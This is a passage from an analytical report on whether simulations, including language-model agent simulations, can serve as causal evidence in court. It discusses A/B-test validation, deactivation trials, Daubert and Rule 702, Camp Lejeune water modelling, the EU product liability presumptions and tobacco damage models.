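Technology companies run thousands of randomised experiments, called A/B tests, on their users. In each test, the company randomly shows users one of two versions of a page and compares what they do. Because past A/B tests provide known causal effects, they can be used to test a simulation. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026), by two Amazon researchers, did this with 67 comparisons from marketing tests on a large shopping site.

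For each comparison, the researchers created 1,000 AI agents, each modelled on a real customer from the original test. They gave a general-purpose AI model each customer's profile, showed it both versions of an advertisement, and asked whether the customer would click on each one. The simulated effect was the difference in click rates between the two versions. The simulated effects were repeatedly larger than the real ones, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect.

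The agents predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70 per cent of cases. Always guessing that the new version does better would have scored 57 per cent. The real effects were so small and noisy that repeating an actual experiment would have given the same direction only 69 per cent of the time. Because those two benchmarks are so close, Hut and Masoero concluded that the agents' score was not clear evidence that they could predict direction. When Hut and Masoero sorted the tests into launch, don't launch and inconclusive, the agents agreed with the real decision 41 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice.

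Hut and Masoero then tried to correct the agents' answers. They simulated the customers' behaviour before each test, with both groups seeing the same advertisement, so the true effect was zero and the real click rates were known. They used the errors in these simulations to work out how to adjust the answers. On the 16 tests where they tried this, the squared error in the predicted effect fell by a factor of about 77. This is a big improvement, but most of the real effects were small, so shrinking any exaggerated estimates towards zero would remove much of the error. An expert would therefore need more than this improvement to show that a feature did harm.

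If uncorrected agents overreact to a banner, they may also overreact to autoplay or a warning label, and a simulation built from them would overstate the feature's effect. The same correction may not work for depression, which takes far longer to develop than a decision to click. But a court could use the same design. A claimant's expert could ask the company for the results of past experiments on its feed, with some sealed until she has committed to her predictions.

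### A platform model and its banned users

Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, tested SimSoM, an agent-based model of a social network in which simulated users write posts and reshare what appears in their feeds. They calibrated it to 819,952 posts and reshares by 74,234 people who discussed Covid-19 vaccines in Italian on Twitter, and compared 50 runs with the real data.

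Original posts made up 58 per cent of activity in the simulation and 55 per cent in the real data, and activity was similarly concentrated in a small group of users. The simulation matched other features less well. Its median user acted about three times, compared with once in the real data, and the typical delay before a post's first reshare was nearly five hours, compared with about six minutes. Verdolotti and colleagues argue that the delay doesn't matter for their purpose because they measure daily totals. That seems fair, but the delay would matter a lot in a case about notifications that draw people back within minutes.

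Verdolotti and colleagues also tested whether the model could evaluate bans. They used four methods to rank the users who spread the most low-quality content, removed those users one by one, and tracked how much resharing of such content was left. The curves for the real and simulated data were very similar under all four methods, which they describe as reproducing the observed effectiveness of moderation. But they removed the real users only by deleting them from a finished dataset. Twitter had not banned those users for the test, so nobody measured how their followers reacted to a ban. The match is useful because it shows that the simulation concentrates influence in the same way as the real network, but it does not test the model against the measured effect of a ban.

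The main finding came from comparing two ways of removing the five worst spreaders' posts from 30 simulated networks. The researchers first deleted those users' later posts after the run had finished. They then repeated the run and banned the same users on day 186, so that everyone else could react. With the best ranking method, deletion cut the share of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points, but the ban cut it by only 5.9. About 21 per cent of the expected benefit disappeared because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts instead. With the second-best method, the loss was 12 per cent.

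Something like this probably happens on real platforms, which is a good reason to distrust calculations that delete a product's effect and leave everything else unchanged. The size of the loss is less certain, because it depends on the model's rules for filling feeds and choosing what to reshare, and no real ban has tested whether those rules still hold once the worst spreaders are gone.

Goyal and colleagues, who proposed calculating probabilities of necessity from simulated communities, recommend closing this gap. They would treat a simulator as good enough if its outcome rates with and without an intervention are close to the real ones, and they note that researchers have already measured the effects of actual bans, quarantines and explanations for removed posts. In their example of a bot that answers uncivil messages, 8 per cent of simulated threads with the bot turned into severe harassment.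 If the real figure were 15 per cent, the probability of necessity would drop from 73 per cent to 50, which is no longer more likely than not.

Goyal and colleagues also calculate a probability of sufficiency, the chance that a thread which stayed civil with the bot would have turned into severe harassment without it. In their example, this is only 24 per cent. The bot's absence was probably necessary for the harassment that occurred, but most threads that stayed civil with the bot would also have stayed civil without it. A company deciding whether to install the bot everywhere would care about the probability of sufficiency, while a person harassed in a thread without the bot would care about the probability of necessity.

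### Agents built from language models

Hut and Masoero's agents were language models, which many newer simulations use in place of hand-written rules. These agents can argue, joke and remember, so their conversations look much more human than an older simulation's output. Asking experts whether a simulation looks plausible is therefore an even weaker test than before.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such simulations, found in a search completed in March 2025. Fifteen were validated only subjectively, such as by asking people whether the behaviour seemed believable, and another seven were validated mainly that way. Some researchers asked a language model to judge. None of the 35 studies included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary, and most relied on a single run, although the same prompt can produce different answers each time.

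Comparisons with real data often tested the wrong thing. Researchers studying how a feed's ranking affects its users might check whether the simulated posts resembled real ones in style, which is irrelevant unless the ranking depends on style. The relevant comparison is how and when users respond to one another, and how the platform's design changes that. Language models add another problem, because their training data may describe the events they are supposed to predict. An expert who tests her agents on the 2022 Italian election is not using held-out data if the model's training data included the results.

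Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) did use that election in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*. They gave 100 agents political leanings and activity levels from real Twitter users and let them talk for 21 simulated days. They ran the simulation ten times under each set of conditions. The agents wrote coherent posts and formed a realistic network, but their tone and toxicity varied less than in the real data. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports the same complaint from other critics, that agents drift towards an average personality. This could be a serious defect in a lawsuit, because the people a feed injures and the posts that injure them may be far from average.

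Composta and colleagues also varied the underlying model, the starting network and the way the platform recommended posts, and found no significant differences. Such a result would be poor evidence for a company claiming that its recommendations are harmless, because agents that hardly react to any change in their surroundings can't show what a change of feed does to people. The study used Llama 2 and Llama 3.2, which are well behind current language models. Newer agents may do better, but each new model needs to be tested.

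### The deactivation trials

An experimental benchmark already exists for social media and mood. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the United States before the 2020 election. All were adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered $150 to a random 27 per cent of them to stay off it for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to stay off for the first week only. Afterwards, the researchers asked all participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

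The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The last column shows them as ranks, assuming moods follow a bell curve.

| Group | Improvement in mood (standard deviations) | Someone in the exact middle moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 0.060 | 52.4th percentile |
| Instagram users | 0.041 | 51.6th percentile |
| Women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram | 0.111 | 54.4th percentile |

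These effects are small. Allcott and colleagues compare them with an average gain of 0.27 from psychological treatments. The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is weaker and is no longer significant after a correction for the many outcomes the researchers examined. The figure for young women comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs confirmation. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

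A simulation of Facebook or Instagram should reproduce these numbers. To test one, an expert would simulate the trial, with adults of the same ages and habits, one week off against six, and rival apps still available. Rival apps matter because people who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. A model that predicts an improvement of half a standard deviation greatly overstates the effect of a short break. Passing the test is limited evidence for a model, though, because the 95 per cent interval for the Instagram estimate runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.07 standard deviations, so two models could pass with predictions that differ sevenfold.

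Allcott and colleagues also applied standard non-experimental methods to their own participants and compared the estimates with the trial's results. The estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. An expert who has calibrated her model to survey correlations therefore can't correct its result by reducing it by a fixed percentage.

The trials leave much of any claim about teenagers untested. Nobody under 18 took part, and fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. Participants reported their moods, which is not the same as a diagnosis of depression. Most had also used the platform for years before they stopped, and five extra weeks away may not undo an injury that began at 13. But teenagers might also adapt to the app, or benefit from it more than adults do.

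Participants also quit individually, while their friends stayed. If a whole school gave up the app, its pupils might benefit more, because nobody would miss out on plans made there. Allcott and colleagues cite Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. That study comes closer to testing a whole group's exposure at once, but Facebook had no news feed at the time.

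Because the trial was short, a modeller has to assume more about the effect's later course than about anything else. Suppose two experts' models match the Instagram result exactly, but one assumes that the effect reaches 0.041 standard deviations within five weeks and stays there, while the other assumes that it keeps growing at the same rate, reaching about 1.3 after three years. The larger figure is hard to believe, since it is more than three times the decline in young people's emotional state between 2008 and 2022, which Allcott and colleagues put at 0.37 on a somewhat different scale. But many values between 0.041 and 1.3 are believable, and the five-week result is consistent with all of them.

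## How courts and agencies screen modelled evidence

A judge must allow a claimant's simulation of the app into evidence before a jury can hear about it. In American federal courts, the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert who presents the simulation must be qualified, and her testimony must help to decide a fact in dispute. Her testimony must also rest on sufficient data and come from reliable methods that she has applied reliably to the case. Either side can ask the judge to exclude the other's expert on any of these grounds.

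The judge's decision on whether to admit an expert often decides the lawsuit. Berger (2011) explains in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* that a claimant who loses her only expert on causation usually can't reach a jury. An appeals court will overturn the exclusion only if the trial judge abused his discretion. If the judge admits the expert and the appeals court later disagrees, the claimant may not get a new trial with a better expert.

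### Reliability and fit

The Supreme Court defined the judge's task in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the Bendectin case mentioned earlier. Expert testimony has to be reliable, and it has to fit the question the court is deciding. The justices listed several factors that bear on reliability and told judges to apply them flexibly. For the app model, they might lead to questions like these:

| Daubert factor | What a judge could ask |
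|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone compared the model with an experiment, or only with the survey used to fit it? |
| Peer review and publication | Have independent modellers examined this model, including its code and inputs? |
| Error rate and standards | How wrong have its estimates of known effects been, and what rules governed the choice of inputs? |
| General acceptance | Do epidemiologists use this method for this kind of question? |

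Approximate Bayesian computation and the g-formula both have large literatures, so an expert who uses either can do well on the criteria of peer review and general acceptance. But the same accepted method would fit Model A and Model B equally well. An error rate is harder to supply, because she can only report how well the model reproduced experimental results, if any exist.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "simply too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and need not accept a connection merely because the expert asserts it. The plaintiff, a 37-year-old smoker with a family history of lung cancer, blamed his own lung cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed a different type of cancer after researchers injected them with massive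 doses of PCBs. They also cited four studies of workers, one of which did not mention PCBs.

The app survey found that heavy users are more often depressed. There is a gap of this kind between that finding and the opinion that heavy use caused their depression, and Model A closes it only by making an assumption.

Two years later, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, the Court extended the judge's duty to all experts, including engineers. It also required experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work. A modeller who would report several competing models in a journal article should therefore present them in court too.

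Many courts nonetheless treated Rule 702's requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), this was why the federal judiciary amended the rule in 2023. The text now states that the party offering the expert must show the judge that her testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. The amendment also emphasises that her opinion must stay within what her method can support. Model A's expert could say that, if nothing else makes heavy users more depressed, heavy use caused 100 cases. She could not drop that condition without evidence for it.

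Rule 702's "more likely than not" standard applies to the testimony, and the claimant still has to prove her injury separately. A well-run trial that found a risk ratio of 1.5 could easily pass Rule 702 and still not be enough for her to win.

### Why judges exclude experts

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Order* (2025) on contaminated water at the Camp Lejeune military base lists many examples of excluded expert evidence. In most of them, the expert had not used a simulation, but a simulation can have the same faults.

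Experts often fail to address a rival explanation. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), part of the litigation over the weedkiller Roundup, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a cancer specialist who had not reliably ruled out obesity as a cause of the claimant's cancer. In the app case, the equivalent rival explanation is vulnerability to depression. A simulation that leaves out this vulnerability does not exclude it as a cause, and the omission won't be visible in the output.

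Courts can also exclude expert evidence if the expert chose results to suit the client. In litigation over Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, an appeals court called cherry-picking a "quintessential example" of applying a method unreliably. An expert who fitted 20 sets of regressions, like those in the study of car workers, and presented only the largest effect would be cherry-picking, but the judge might never learn about the other 19.

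Judges have also excluded a vehicle safety expert who never tested his hypothesis, in *Nease v. Ford* (2017), and another expert whose report contained a "mind-boggling number of errors", in *EEOC v. Freeman* (2015). A few errors are not enough for exclusion. The North Carolina court refused to exclude a historian over three wrong citations in a report with 132 footnotes.

Even a sound model can fail the *Daubert* requirement of fit, because a method that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. For example, a simulation of what would have happened without the app doesn't fit a claim that the app lacked a warning. The Katrina property owners lost on a similar point, although the appeals court treated it as a failure of proof and did not exclude their expert.

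Excluding expert testimony can still end a large litigation. In March 2026, a federal court in California excluded the experts on general causation in more than 100 pending cases over heavy metals in baby food, according to Winston & Strawn's *A Recipe for Exclusion* (2026). The families alleged that the metals had caused autism and attention-deficit disorder.

### The water at Camp Lejeune

The North Carolina case depends on a model fitted to very few measurements. For decades, wells at Camp Lejeune supplied drinking water that contained industrial solvents. In 2022 Congress allowed people exposed to the water for at least 30 days between August 1953 and December 1987 to sue the government. By August 2026, they had filed 3,773 lawsuits and about 408,500 claims with the Navy, according to the Plaintiffs' Leadership Group and United States' *Joint Status Report* (2026).

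Nobody has measurements of these chemicals in the drinking water from before 1982. A federal health agency, the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), reconstructed the earlier concentrations so that it could study birth defects and childhood cancers. In one housing area, Tarawa Terrace, the contamination came from a dry cleaner across the street. The agency simulated how groundwater flowed beneath the area, how the cleaning solvent PCE travelled with it to the supply wells, and how water from the different wells mixed at the treatment plant. It then estimated an average concentration for each month back to the 1950s and used Monte Carlo simulations to express the uncertainty. But monthly pumping records existed only for 1978 and parts of 1981 to 1985, so the modellers also had to estimate how much water each well had supplied.

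In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed this work for the Navy. It said nobody could check the predictions for the first 30 years because there were no measurements to compare them with. It concluded that the Tarawa Terrace results could give a general idea of when exposure occurred and how large it was, but "should not be used to characterize exposure of individual people". ATSDR also told residents that its estimates could not show whether the water had made them ill. In a later report on other parts of the base, it revised this statement to say that the estimates "alone" could not show this.

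Two of the claimants' experts tested the Tarawa Terrace model by extending it from 1995 to 2008 and comparing it with samples from monitoring wells. They found a good overall fit. The comparison is useful evidence about how the solvent moves underground, but it doesn't directly test how much solvent was in the tap water in 1960.

The government's expert Alexandros Spiliotopoulos argued that the estimates were too high. One of his objections concerned the retardation factor, which sets how far a chemical lags behind the groundwater carrying it. A higher value means PCE reached the wells later, so early residents drank less of it. He calculated a value of 4.3 from site measurements and said most of the site data lay outside the range ATSDR had tried. If he is right, the Monte Carlo runs left out the more realistic values, and the spread of their results understates the uncertainty. He also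 objected that the uncertainty analysis for another area, Hadnot Point, varied only the pumping schedules.

In December 2025 the court let nearly all of these experts testify, on both sides. The judges treated the dispute over inputs as a question of how much weight the evidence deserved. They also noted that strict screening matters less in trials like these, where a judge decides the case and there is no jury to confuse. The main exception was that the court barred Spiliotopoulos from giving his own opinion on when the dry cleaner began releasing PCE, because he had not shown he was qualified to interpret the historical records.

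The government had also asked the court to stop claimants from using the model to work out individual exposure. Its brief, *Reply iso Motion to Exclude ATSDR experts* (2025), quotes a book by Mustafa Aral, who helped to build the model and now testifies for the claimants. Aral wrote that nobody should use a model to answer a question other than the one it was developed for. The claimants' lawyers responded in *Plaintiffs Memorandum In Response to U.S. Motion to Exclude* (Plaintiffs' Leadership Group, 2025) that a person's exposure to a chemical is a separate question from its level in the water, and that the court would reach exposure later.

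The judges agreed that the request was premature. They declined to find that the model was irrelevant to individual exposure in every case, or that it was sufficient to establish exposure in any. Some of its estimates might be reliable enough and others not, depending on the period and the available data. That seems sensible, since there are measurements from around 1984 but none from around 1955. Even an accurate monthly figure doesn't show how much water a particular Marine drank or where he drank it.

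In February 2026 the court put many of the remaining Rule 702 disputes on hold to bring forward the first test trials. In June, three of the four judges ruled on the claimants' unusually low burden of proof. The 2022 Act lets claimants win if causation is "at least as likely as not", so a probability of exactly 50 per cent is enough. The government complained that the claimants' experts had relaxed their scientific methods to match. Mealey's *Camp Lejeune Orders Set Standards For Experts, Allow Some Offset Of Damages* (2026) reports that the judges held that the Act does not relax Rule 702. An expert may therefore need less certainty about her conclusion, but her method must be as sound as in any other case.

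The first trial had finished by early November and was awaiting a ruling. Weston (2026) reports in *Camp Lejeune litigation gains momentum as judge allows evidence from first trial* that the judge allowed its scientific evidence to carry over into a second trial, due to begin on 9 November. The arguments have since extended well beyond the water model. In *DOJ cites $330 trillion in Camp Lejeune claims* (Weston, 2026), the federal scientist Frank Bove disputes the government's reading of research on kidney cancer.

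### Admissibility or weight

The Camp Lejeune judges followed *Sommerville v. Union Carbide*, a 2025 decision in which their appeals court warned trial judges against excluding an expert because they dislike the data she put into her model. On this view, competent modellers often disagree about which inputs to use, and a judge who picks the better ones before trial is doing the factfinder's job. Cross-examination can expose a weak input without depriving the claimant of her whole case.

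Lawyers for defendants reply that the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to stop judges from passing basic questions of reliability to juries. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) argues that some courts still do this, and gives the federal social media litigation as an example. The rule's wording partly supports them. It makes "sufficient facts or data" a condition of admission, so a judge can't treat every objection to the data as a question of weight for the jury. Jurors also can't rerun a simulation, and a precise figure with a narrow interval may impress them more than it should.

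In the Camp Lejeune litigation, the government also gave practical reasons for ruling on experts early. It said that early rulings would help the parties settle, and that the claimants had submitted scores of duplicative reports (United States, *U.S. Response to Plaintiffs' Motion to Reserve Admissibility Determinations*, 2025). The claimants' lawyers objected that many of their clients were sick or dying and could not wait for "a protracted and unnecessary Daubert exercise" (Plaintiffs' Leadership Group, 2025).

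A workable rule would let jurors resolve a dispute over an input but not guess at a missing one. Suppose one survey finds that 25 per cent of heavy users are vulnerable to depression and another finds 30 per cent, while both find 20 per cent among light users. The number of cases due to the app is then 75 using the first survey or 50 using the second, and a jury can hear both experts and choose. If nobody has measured vulnerability, the expert has no evidence for the assumption that produces her result, and jurors asked to weigh it could only guess. The judge could still let her use the simulation to illustrate what would follow if the assumption were true.

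### Computer output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not cover output from artificial intelligence that a party offers without calling an expert. As an example, Furman describes a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence therefore drafted Rule 707, which would hold such output to Rule 702's reliability standards. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

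Most commenters thought the draft rule's term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no problem that needed a rule yet. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. But others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

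In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it for further study. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the output would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

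The rule would change little for the simulations discussed here, because a party almost always needs an expert to present one, and Rule 702 already covers experts, including those who use AI to reach their opinions. An expert who builds simulated teenagers from language models therefore can't avoid questions about them by saying that the program produced the answer.

### Models behind regulations

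Courts are usually more lenient with a regulator's model. When someone challenges a regulation, American judges generally ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily, and they uphold its model if it bears a rational relation to reality. In 1978, for example, power companies and the state of Ohio challenged a federal plan to control sulphur dioxide. According to Uchitel and Tanana, the appeals court said it was not its job to decide whether the agency's pollution model was the best possible one.

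Under a 1993 ruling on a Forest Service model, the agency must disclose the model's data and assumptions, consider public comments, and make the final decision itself instead of leaving it to the computer. Disclosing the data and assumptions would also help an opposing party in a lawsuit.

Judges have still rejected agency models that were unsuited to the activity or place in question, or whose assumptions conflicted with known facts. Agencies have also lost after failing to answer criticism of a model's method. But the legal scholars Uchitel and Tanana cite think courts are often too lenient. Some judges assume a model must be correct because it is mathematical, even when it shows signs of serious problems.

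Some of the difference is justified because regulations look ahead, and agencies often have to act before anyone can be certain. An agency that wants to switch off autoplay at night for children under 16 needs a reasonable estimate of how much sleep they would gain, and it can revise the rule if the estimate proves wrong. It doesn't have to show that autoplay injured a particular child, which is what a court would have to decide before ordering a company to pay for a past injury.

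ATSDR's water model has served both purposes. According to the government's brief in the Camp Lejeune case, it informed the policy that lets veterans receive benefits for certain illnesses without proving that the water caused them. That policy deliberately gives veterans the benefit of the doubt, so a model can be good enough to support it and still be too uncertain to establish one Marine's dose.

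### Europe's presumptions

The European Union is making causation easier to prove in some cases. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but the directive helps her in two ways.

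First, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. For a social media company, the evidence might include the logs and experiments that outside modellers usually lack.

The directive also lets a court presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The court can do the same if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, provided the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

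This should reduce the need for simulations most where the injury closely matches the defect. If a driverless car's software fails to recognise pedestrians and the car hits one, the claimant may not need a model of what would have happened otherwise. Depression is a harder case, because it has many causes and is not obviously a typical result of a defective feed. A claimant may still want a model to show that a causal link is likely, and the company may offer its own to rebut the presumption.

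## Tobacco: from population models to liability

When American states began suing the tobacco industry in the 1990s, scientists had agreed for about thirty years that smoking causes lung cancer. The states' experts therefore used models to estimate what the harm from smoking had cost, rather than to show that smoking could do harm. Other experts tried to estimate how much of that cost was due to the companies' deception rather than to smoking itself, and their estimates were much harder to defend.

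Mississippi and Minnesota filed the first suits in 1994 to make the tobacco industry repay what Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had spent on illness caused by smoking. Mississippi, Minnesota, Florida and Texas settled in 1997 and 1998 (Wyant and Parente, 2003, *Use of Medicaid and Medicare Administrative Claims Data in Litigation and Regulation*). In November 1998 the other 46 states accepted $206 billion over 25 years, along with limits on cigarette marketing.

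### What smoking cost Minnesota

Wyant and Parente worked on the estimates for Minnesota. They mainly used 224 million insurance claims, the electronic bills that doctors and hospitals had sent to the state's Medicaid programme over 15 years. Such records are fairly reliable because the programme uses them to pay providers, so everyone involved has a reason to get them right. But the bills don't record what an illness would have cost if the patient had never smoked, so the analysts had to calculate it.

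They did this for one disease, year, age and sex at a time. Their example is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a group of lung conditions that includes emphysema, in men aged 50. With invented figures for 10,000 such men, the calculation goes like this:

1. Add up each man's medical costs for the year.
2. Pick out the men treated for COPD. Say there are 260, who cost $2.34 million between them.
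3. Use a survey to find out how many of the men smoke. Say it is 40 per cent.
4. Take from medical studies the chance that a man needs treatment for COPD in a given year, say 5 per cent for smokers and 1 per cent for non-smokers.
5. Work out how many of the COPD patients smoke. The 4,000 smokers produce 200 cases and the 6,000 non-smokers produce 60, so the share is 77 per cent.
6. Compare the average yearly cost of a man with COPD, $9,000, with that of a man without it, $3,000.
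7. Reduce the total from step 2 by three fractions:

smoking-attributable cost = $2.34 million × 200/260 × (5 − 1)/5 × (9,000 − 3,000)/9,000 = $960,000

The first fraction removes patients who don't smoke. The second, 1 − 1/RR with a risk ratio of five, removes smokers who would have had COPD anyway. The third removes the medical costs that a man of that age would have had without the disease. This leaves 160 extra cases caused by smoking, at $6,000 each. A state can use the second fraction without knowing which patients smoking made ill, because the state paid for all of them.

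The analysts repeated this for the other groups and diseases and added up the results. They concluded that smoking accounted for 11 per cent of what Minnesota's Medicaid programme spent on medical services and 3 per cent of its nursing home fees.

Much of the work was interpreting the bills. If a doctor tested a heavy smoker for lung cancer and found none, the bill might still carry the code for lung cancer, since the insurer could otherwise refuse to pay for the test. Wyant and Parente therefore counted a patient as having a disease only after a hospital stay with that disease as the main diagnosis, or after visits to a doctor for it in two different quarters of the year. They also ignored lung cancer and stroke in anyone under 40. These rules tended to lower the estimate, which suited the plaintiffs because smoking-related costs were so large that arguing over small additions would have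 wasted the court's time.

The analysts also counted all of a patient's medical costs for the year, not only the bills that named the disease, which raised the estimate. They had good reason to, because an infection after lung cancer surgery appears in the records as an infection. But this choice made the estimate easy for the industry to attack at the trial in 1998. William Wecker, a statistician working for the defence, testified that the estimate included haemorrhoids, schizophrenia and broken bones, according to the Associated Press article *Defendants seek to introduce state's tobacco-related investments in trial*.

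The cost of broken bones should mostly cancel out in step 6, as long as men with COPD break bones about as often as other men their age. Wecker's objection matters when the two groups differ for some other reason. If poverty, for example, added $1,000 a year to the costs of the men with COPD, the extra cost due to the disease would be $5,000 instead of $6,000, and the total would fall from $960,000 to $800,000. The error would be serious, but most of the bill would remain. According to Minnesota Daily's *Plaintiffs attack credibility of tobacco defense statistician*, the state's lawyer answered by citing reports by the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, which found that smoking further raises the risk of several diseases in people already at risk from other factors.

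Scott Zeger, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins University, explained a simplified version of the model to the jury. Associated Press' *State explains its $1.77 billion tobacco claim* reports that, under questioning, he agreed this version accounted for age, sex and smoking but not alcohol, family history or diet. The state and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota were claiming $1.77 billion. Bob Weber, a lawyer for the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, told jurors that the margin of error was plus or minus 111 per cent, so the true figure could be zero.

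If Weber was right, the range ran from about minus $0.2 billion to $3.7 billion. That would be a good reason to doubt the amount, but a poor reason to think that smoking had cost Minnesota nothing, because the evidence that smoking causes disease came from outside the model, and treating disease costs money. The amount is still hard to estimate precisely. *State-Level Medicaid Expenditures Attributable to Smoking* (Armour, Finkelstein and Fiebelkorn, 2009) used a different model for all the states and also attributed 11 per cent of Medicaid spending to smoking, but with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 17 per cent.

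The companies settled during closing arguments, before the jury reached a verdict. They agreed to pay the state $6.1 billion and Blue Cross $469 million, as Wyant later testified. These amounts don't confirm the estimate, because the plaintiffs had also asked for punitive damages. The national settlement fell short of what such models produced. Coller, Harrison and McInnes (2002), in *Evaluating the tobacco settlement damage awards*, calculated that it covered only 40 per cent of the Medicaid treatment costs that smoking had already caused.

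### A world with honest tobacco companies

Minnesota's model compared the real world with one in which smokers were as healthy as non-smokers. But the companies were accused of deceiving people about the risks, not of selling cigarettes, which was legal. If they had told the truth, many people would still have smoked. As in the flood cases described earlier, the estimate of harm depends on the baseline chosen.

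Suppose that 30 per cent of the 10,000 men would have smoked if the companies had been honest, instead of 40 per cent:

| World | Men who smoke | COPD cases | Cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 4,000 | 260 | – |
| Nobody smokes | 0 | 100 | $960,000 |
| Honest companies | 3,000 | 220 | $240,000 |

The misconduct cost a quarter of what smoking cost. If honesty would have changed only how many men smoked, and not how dangerous each cigarette was, the calculation is short:

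cost of the misconduct = number of men × (actual smoking rate − honest smoking rate) × extra risk × extra cost per case

= 10,000 × (0.40 − 0.30) × 0.04 × $6,000 = $240,000

Bills, surveys and medical studies can supply every number here except what the smoking rate would have been if the companies had been honest, which nobody has observed. Each percentage point in that rate changes the result by $24,000. A real estimate would need a separate rate for each kind of person and each level of smoking, because lies about health may affect a worried man of 50 differently from a girl of 15.

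The federal government's lawsuit against the industry, filed in 1999, came closer to this baseline but did not reach it. *United States' Written Direct Examination of Timothy Wyant, Ph.D* (Wyant, 2005) describes the government statistician's model of people who became addicted before age 21 between 1954 and 2000, the period of the alleged wrongdoing. The main definition counted people who smoked more than five cigarettes a day as addicted, which gave 57 million adults. The model estimated that smoking would kill 13.4 million of them early by 2050, with each losing an average of 12.9 years of life. It estimated the cost of treating their smoking-related diseases at $839.8 billion in 2001 dollars.

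As instructed, Wyant measured these effects against people who had never smoked, so 13.4 million is not the number of people the deception killed. If three-quarters of these smokers would have started smoking anyway, and ran the same risks as the rest, the deception would account for about 3.4 million of the deaths. The team reported results for six combinations of age limit and addiction threshold, all using the same comparison.

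A judge dismissed the government's claim for medical costs in 2001, so the model was never needed to justify a repayment. The court later found the companies liable for racketeering because of their deception.

Three Minnesota health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide medical care to their members, tried to estimate the cost of the tobacco companies' misconduct. For the purposes of the ruling, the companies conceded that they had conspired to mislead the public, so only causation and damages were in dispute. The HMOs offered studies of how many of their members smoked and how much that smoking cost. In *Group Health Plan, Inc. v. Philip Morris, Inc.*, Judge Magnuson (2002) held that such studies could prove the claim only if the companies were liable for all smoking-related illness, whether or not any wrongdoing had caused it. Minnesota law did not make them liable for all such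 illness.

Magnuson also rejected evidence about smokers elsewhere, which raised the problem of borrowed inputs again. The HMOs argued that the companies had told the same lies in Minnesota as in Massachusetts. He replied that the HMOs still had to show that people in the two states would have reacted in the same way.

Jeffrey Harris, an economist and practising doctor, was the only one of the HMOs' 14 experts who had modelled what would have happened without the conspiracy. One of the two effects he estimated was that honest competition would have produced less dangerous cigarettes sooner. The average cigarette's tar had fallen from 37 milligrams in 1953 to 12 in 1994, while the industry spent less than a quarter as much on research per dollar of sales as chemical companies did. Harris concluded that the same reduction would have taken at most 16 years with comparable spending.

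Better-informed people would also have smoked less. Harris estimated that the rate at which people took up smoking would have fallen by 9 per cent a year for about fifty years, and that 4.5 per cent of smokers would have quit each year, compared with the actual 2 to 4 per cent.

Small differences in the annual decline add up. If the rate of starting falls by 9 per cent a year, it drops to 15 per cent of its original level after twenty years, compared with 36 per cent if it falls by 5 per cent a year. Magnuson called Harris's figure an "inspired guess", since many other social changes could have slowed the decline. The quitting rate came from studies of anti-smoking campaigns, which, he pointed out, had done more than give people accurate information.

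Magnuson also objected that Harris had treated the two effects as unrelated. News that cigarettes had become safer might have persuaded more people to smoke. In the COPD example, suppose that safer cigarettes cut a smoker's yearly risk from 5 to 4 per cent. If 30 per cent of the men still smoke, there are 190 cases in the honest world and the savings are $420,000. If the news keeps 38 per cent of them smoking, there are 214 cases and the savings are only $276,000.

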